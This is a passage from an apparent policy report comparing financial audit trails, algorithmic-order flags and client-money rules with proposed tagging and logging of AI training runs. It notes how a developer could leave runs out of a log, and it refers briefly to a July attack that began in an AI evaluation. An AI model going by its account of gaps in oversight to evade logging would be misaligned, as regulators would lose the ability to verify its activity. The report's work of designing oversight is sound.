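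| India's separation plan | Civil and military facilities | India's own classification | Accounts for the safeguarded side | IAEA, civil side only | Critics: imports free domestic uranium for weapons | Duties that follow lineage; the developer should not classify its own sites unchecked |

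## Comparison with rules for finance

Share trading is more like AI development than chemistry or nuclear power is, because an order to buy shares, like a run, is a digital event that software can start without anyone watching. German exchanges have required tags on computer-generated orders for more than ten years, and US regulators have a log of orders in nearly all US shares and share options. Financial regulators have also long dealt with firms that failed to keep records or spent money they were supposed to hold separately.

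### Flags on orders made by algorithms

In algorithmic trading, a program decides what to trade or how to place the order. High-frequency trading is the fastest form, in which programs place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, says legislators passed the High-Frequency Trading Act in 2013 to counter the risks of both. The act took effect on 15 May 2013, according to BaFin's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2013). Traders must mark every order that an algorithm generates and identify the algorithm, and supervisors may ask about its strategy and trading limits. The act amended older statutes, such as the Stock Exchange Act, as the English translation in BaFin's *Hochfrequenzhandelsgesetz* (2014) shows. Exchanges that already policed their members' orders could therefore also enforce the marking requirement.

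The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, extended the idea across the bloc in January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires an exchange to record the code of the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell and, separately, the code of the one that chose how to carry out the order. The entries are separate because different programs often do the two jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which handle the orders that follow. If one program decides to sell 50,000 shares and another splits the sale into 500 orders, all 500 carry both codes.

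The trading firm assigns these codes itself. It must give each algorithm its own code, use that code in every market and never reuse it for another algorithm. But a firm that rewrites half of an algorithm has to judge whether it is still the same one. An AI rule can remove the need for that judgement by identifying each model by its fingerprint.

High-frequency trading firms must also keep their own chronological records of every order, including cancelled ones, using clocks accurate to 100 microseconds, which is far more precise than OpenAI's July transcripts were.

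### How supervisors find a false flag

The exchange's software can easily catch a missing flag by rejecting any order with an empty field. False flags are harder to catch, and how much harder depends on who else knows the truth.

| Part of the order record | Who knows whether it is true | Similar entry for an AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Time, price and quantity | The firm and the exchange | Processor-hours, if the machines are rented |
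| Firm that sent the order | The firm and the exchange | Account that started the run, if the machines are rented |
| Client behind the order | The firm and the client | Usually none |
| Person or algorithm that decided | The firm alone | Purpose and risk class |

The timing of orders gives the exchange some indirect evidence about the last row. If an order marked as a person's decision comes a ten-thousandth of a second after a price change, no person made that decision. Timing does not show whether an order was attributed to the wrong algorithm, so a supervisor has to ask for the firm's records and compare the algorithm's instructions with what it did.

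Financial supervisors can check a trading firm's order records against the exchange's. EU law requires both to keep these records for five years and hand them over on request (European Commission, 2016). If a firm altered the price or time in its own copy, that copy would no longer match the exchange's.

Two copies of a record help only if somebody compares them. In March 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for errors in reports on about 220 million transactions. The errors ran from November 2007 to March 2017, even though the other party to nearly all of those trades had its own record. A regulator that receives AI logs should therefore compare them automatically from the first day, even if it has few people to investigate the differences.

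It is harder to tell how much supervisors have learned from the flags. In 2016 Germany's central bank published an analysis of high-frequency trading in futures on German shares and government bonds. It found that firms whose programs normally offer to buy and sell at stated prices cut back when markets became turbulent, while more aggressive high-frequency traders became more active and could add to the turbulence. The finding was useful for understanding stability, but it concerned types of trader, which supervisors can often identify from the speed and number of their orders without a code for each algorithm. The codes matter more when one program malfunctions, because an exchange can use them to identify which one to stop.

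### One log for a whole market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to the crash. Staff at two federal agencies needed almost five months to publish a full account, partly because the records were in many places and formats.

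The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already had several partial logs. Two came from settlements, one in 1996 with the body that supervised the Nasdaq market and one in 2000 with a group of options exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining them as slow and error-prone. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body to build a single log.

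Suppose a customer asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A reports the order and then reports passing it to broker B. Broker B reports receiving it and sending it to an exchange, and the exchange reports the sale. Software links these reports into one history. If broker B reports nothing, broker A's report refers to an order that nobody reported receiving, and inspectors can see the gap even if they had no reason to suspect broker B.

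In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges told the SEC that the system was complete. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* calls it the only comprehensive source of its kind. The article also reports that the SEC has cited the system's data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, which involves trading ahead of orders known to be coming.

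Critics doubt that the log was necessary. A commentary on the website of the American Securities Association, a trade group that has sued over the system, points out that prosecutors charged the trader behind the flash crash without it. The charges came only in 2015. A stronger objection is that the trader dealt in stock-index futures, and the log covers shares and share options but not futures. It would have given investigators a much faster account of how the crash spread through the share market, but it would not have included the orders he was charged over. An AI log that covered training but left out evaluations would have the same defect, since July's attack began in an evaluation.

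### Ten times the expected volume

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the log would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' original 2025 budget was $248 million, 4.4 times as much. Building it also cost more than planned. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the total at over $500 million, and a judge quoted by the American Securities Association wrote that setting it up cost eight times the estimate.

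Much of the overrun came from volume. The plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the log took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. If the two units are comparable, the cost per million was about $1.61, well below the expected $3.82. The designers had underestimated how many entries algorithmic trading would produce. By one SEC measure, the number of daily price quotes for options rose about 28-fold between January 2017 and March 2025.

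The designers of an AI log could easily make the same mistake. The earlier estimate of half a terabyte a day was for 30,000 agents, and developers may soon run many more. A budget should allow for at least a tenfold increase, and the rule should specify in advance which entries a developer may drop first.

The SEC has had to make those choices afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements* describes a first round of relief in September 2025, which loosened the rules on linking orders by the next day and on reprocessing late data. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved deeper cuts, estimated to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, and a cap on the cost of future changes. The largest saving, $23.5 million to $32 million a year by the estimates in Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet*, comes from deleting old data. The exchanges may now delete any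 data after three years, and market makers' options quotes, which make up much of the volume, after six months. They also no longer have to reprocess late reports once the final history of an order is complete, which saves up to $17 million more.

These cuts make long-running errors harder to investigate. Goldman's errors lasted almost ten years, and an investigator who discovered something similar today could see only the last three years in the central log. The longer retention period suggested earlier for tags and lineage would prevent the most serious gaps in an AI log.

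### Who pays and who is watched

The exchanges and the industry body paid the whole cost from 2012 until a funding model took effect, according to the CAT NMS Plan website. In 2023 the SEC approved a model that let them pass all of it on to brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in July 2025 (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* explains that the court found the model inconsistent with earlier approvals of the system and wanted a new economic analysis. The judges left the log in place, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes, and did not decide whether the SEC had the power to require it. The SEC approved a revised model on 16 March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court eight days later.

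A legislature can avoid most of this by naming the source of funding in the statute. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the log and pay its own costs from money that Congress appropriates. Brokers and exchanges would report almost the same information as before. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* attributes the proposal partly to the difficulty of running a system with 29 owners. Public funding makes the log depend on annual budgets, but it removes one cause of lawsuits and gives the operator less reason to save money by weakening the log.

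The dispute over privacy went further than the one over cost. The original plan for the log would have collected the names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers of ordinary investors, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defends people's right to "participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. The free-market think tank CEI argues that no practical value could outweigh the log's constitutional problems and lack of a clear statutory basis. A lawsuit in Texas also challenges the SEC's authority.

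The SEC gave up collecting personal data in stages. It dropped social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete what they already held. The log keeps an anonymous code for each customer, so supervisors can still follow one trader across several markets. When they need a name, they ask the broker through an older system, which gives the broker ten business days to answer. Part of the risk has moved to that system, since one commenter told the SEC that a single answer could contain tens of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

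An AI log has less of this problem, because it would cover a few large companies instead of millions of savers. It would still record what individual employees did each day. The central copy could identify each researcher by a code, with the names kept in a separate file that an auditor opens only for the runs she is examining.

### Records that a firm may not rewrite

Since 1997 the SEC's Rule 17a-4 has let brokers keep their required records electronically, but until recently only in write-once form. In December 2016 the industry's self-regulatory body fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that staff could have altered, and it did not have to prove that anyone had done so. Some of the firms had kept hundreds of millions of records this way.

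Brokers complained that write-once storage didn't suit the systems they used for daily business, so they kept a second set of records only to satisfy the rule. In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative. A firm may now use storage that permits changes if the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it. The trail must make it possible to re-create the original record. For example, if a clerk changes a trade from 500 shares to 5,000, the system must still be able to produce the original record, the clerk's name and the time of the change.

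The alternative would appeal to an AI developer because staff could correct a mistaken tag without leaving the wrong one in force. But the developer also runs the system that records the changes, so the alternative needs an outside safeguard, such as top hashes filed with a regulator.

Until 2022, Rule 17a-4 also required brokers with electronic records to name a third party who had access to the records and promised to give them to the SEC if the firm would not. Since then, a firm has been able to name one of its own senior executives instead. That is cheaper and keeps outsiders away from sensitive data. But an AI rule should require a third party, because an executive is a poor substitute when the firm's management wants to withhold the records, which is the case that matters most.

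Both forms of storage protect only the records that are put into them. In December 2021 JPMorgan's US brokerage paid the SEC $125 million because its staff, including supervisors responsible for compliance, had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and the firm had kept almost none of those messages. The following September, 16 more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $1.1 billion for similar failures. Researchers who start an experiment on a few machines outside the scheduler would leave a similar gap in a developer's log. Unlike a text message, the experiment would have no recipient with another copy.

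### Client money and MF Global

The closest financial equivalent of the channel is a bank account. A US futures broker holds deposits from customers to cover possible losses on their trades. The broker must keep this money in accounts labelled as the customers' and may not use it for its own business. Each business day it calculates what it owes its customers and checks that the accounts hold at least that much.

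Suppose a broker owes its customers $1,000 million and has $1,050 million in the separate accounts. The extra $50 million is the broker's own money, a cushion that it may withdraw. If it takes out $200 million to pay a debt, $850 million remains, and its customers are $150 million short.

MF Global, a large New York broker, did this on a much bigger scale. In late October 2011 its lenders were losing confidence because of its heavy bets on European government bonds, and it used customers' money to meet its own payments. On 28 October it moved $200 million out of a customer account, then used most of it to cover an overdraft in London. Its bank, JPMorgan, asked it to confirm in writing that such transfers were lawful, but never received a signed letter. MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October with a shortfall of about $1.6 billion in customers' money. Customers eventually recovered it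 all, but some waited more than two years. The US futures regulator later accused the firm of hiding the deficit in reports it filed.

MF Global separated customers' money from its own only through account names and permissions, which its staff could override under pressure. Regulators responded in 2012 by requiring a senior executive to approve any withdrawal, other than for customers, of more than a quarter of the firm's cushion in customer accounts. The firm must also tell regulators at once. The executive's approval works like the approval of each crossing from the channel.

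The second repair followed another scandal. In July 2012 Russell Wasendorf, the head of the broker Peregrine Financial, admitted that he had forged bank statements for almost 20 years. About $215 million was missing. Regulators had written to the bank to check the balances, but Wasendorf had given them the address of a post office box he controlled, and he answered the letters himself. The fraud ended when the regulators switched to an electronic system that checked balances directly with the bank.

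Since 2013 banks have sent the balances of customer accounts directly to the regulators every day, and software compares them with the broker's figures. In the example, the broker might still claim $1,050 million, but the bank would report $850 million and the $200 million difference would raise an alert. These checks would have exposed Peregrine within a day. They would have helped less at MF Global, where the money left within a few days, but regulators would have learned of the deficit sooner. The bank also doesn't know how much the broker owes its customers. A broker that falsely claimed to owe only $800 million could report the true balance of $850 million and appear to have a surplus, until customers compared their statements with its total.

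Client money can also be mishandled without dishonesty. In June 2010 Britain's financial regulator fined J.P. Morgan Securities £33.3 million for leaving client money in an unsegregated account overnight. The balance varied between $1.9 billion and $23 billion, and the mistake lasted from November 2002 to July 2009. No client lost anything, because the firm stayed solvent. The firm reported the error itself and received a 30% discount on the fine for cooperating. Its outside auditor, PwC, had assured the regulator every year that the firm's arrangements for client money were adequate, and later paid a fine of £1.4 million. An AI auditor who only reads the developer's description of its channel could miss a wrong setting for just as long. Just as PwC could have traced the money for one night, the AI auditor should trace a few actual runs through the channel.

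### A training run has no other side

In all these cases the reliable information came from someone with a separate record and different interests. The exchange has its own copy of each order, broker B reports what broker A sent, and the bank knows its own balances. Usually nobody is in that position for a training run. The developer writes the request, owns the machines, saves the result and keeps the log, so if it leaves a run out of the log, no second record contradicts it.

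An exchange can also refuse an order without a flag, which prevents the trade, whereas a developer can finish a training run on its own. A regulator could similarly issue a number for each run before it starts, but a developer that wanted to hide a run would not ask for one. The number would become compulsory in practice only if the machines could not work without it, which would require new chips.

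Finance manages without outside verification of the algorithm flag itself, which is a fair reason to start tagging AI runs before better checks exist. But the exchange confirms that an order took place, so a supervisor knows how many flags there should be. For AI, only a cloud provider's billing records or a signed statement from the hardware would give the regulator such a total without relying on the developer, and neither would confirm a run's purpose.

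Some runs do have a counterparty. When Irregular tested models for Anthropic, each company could have filed its own record of the network settings, and comparing the records might have revealed their misunderstanding before the first test. Suppliers of training data and practice tasks also know what they delivered and to whom. A rule could require all of them to report directly to the regulator, since Peregrine's regulators learned that a confirmation is unreliable when it passes through the firm it concerns.

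A developer that owns its data centres is like a broker that is also its own bank. Lawmakers could require it to put the data centres into a subsidiary with its own records and auditor, but the subsidiary's managers would still answer to the developer. J.P. Morgan Securities kept its clients' money at a bank in its own group, and for nearly seven years neither company noticed that the account was not segregated.
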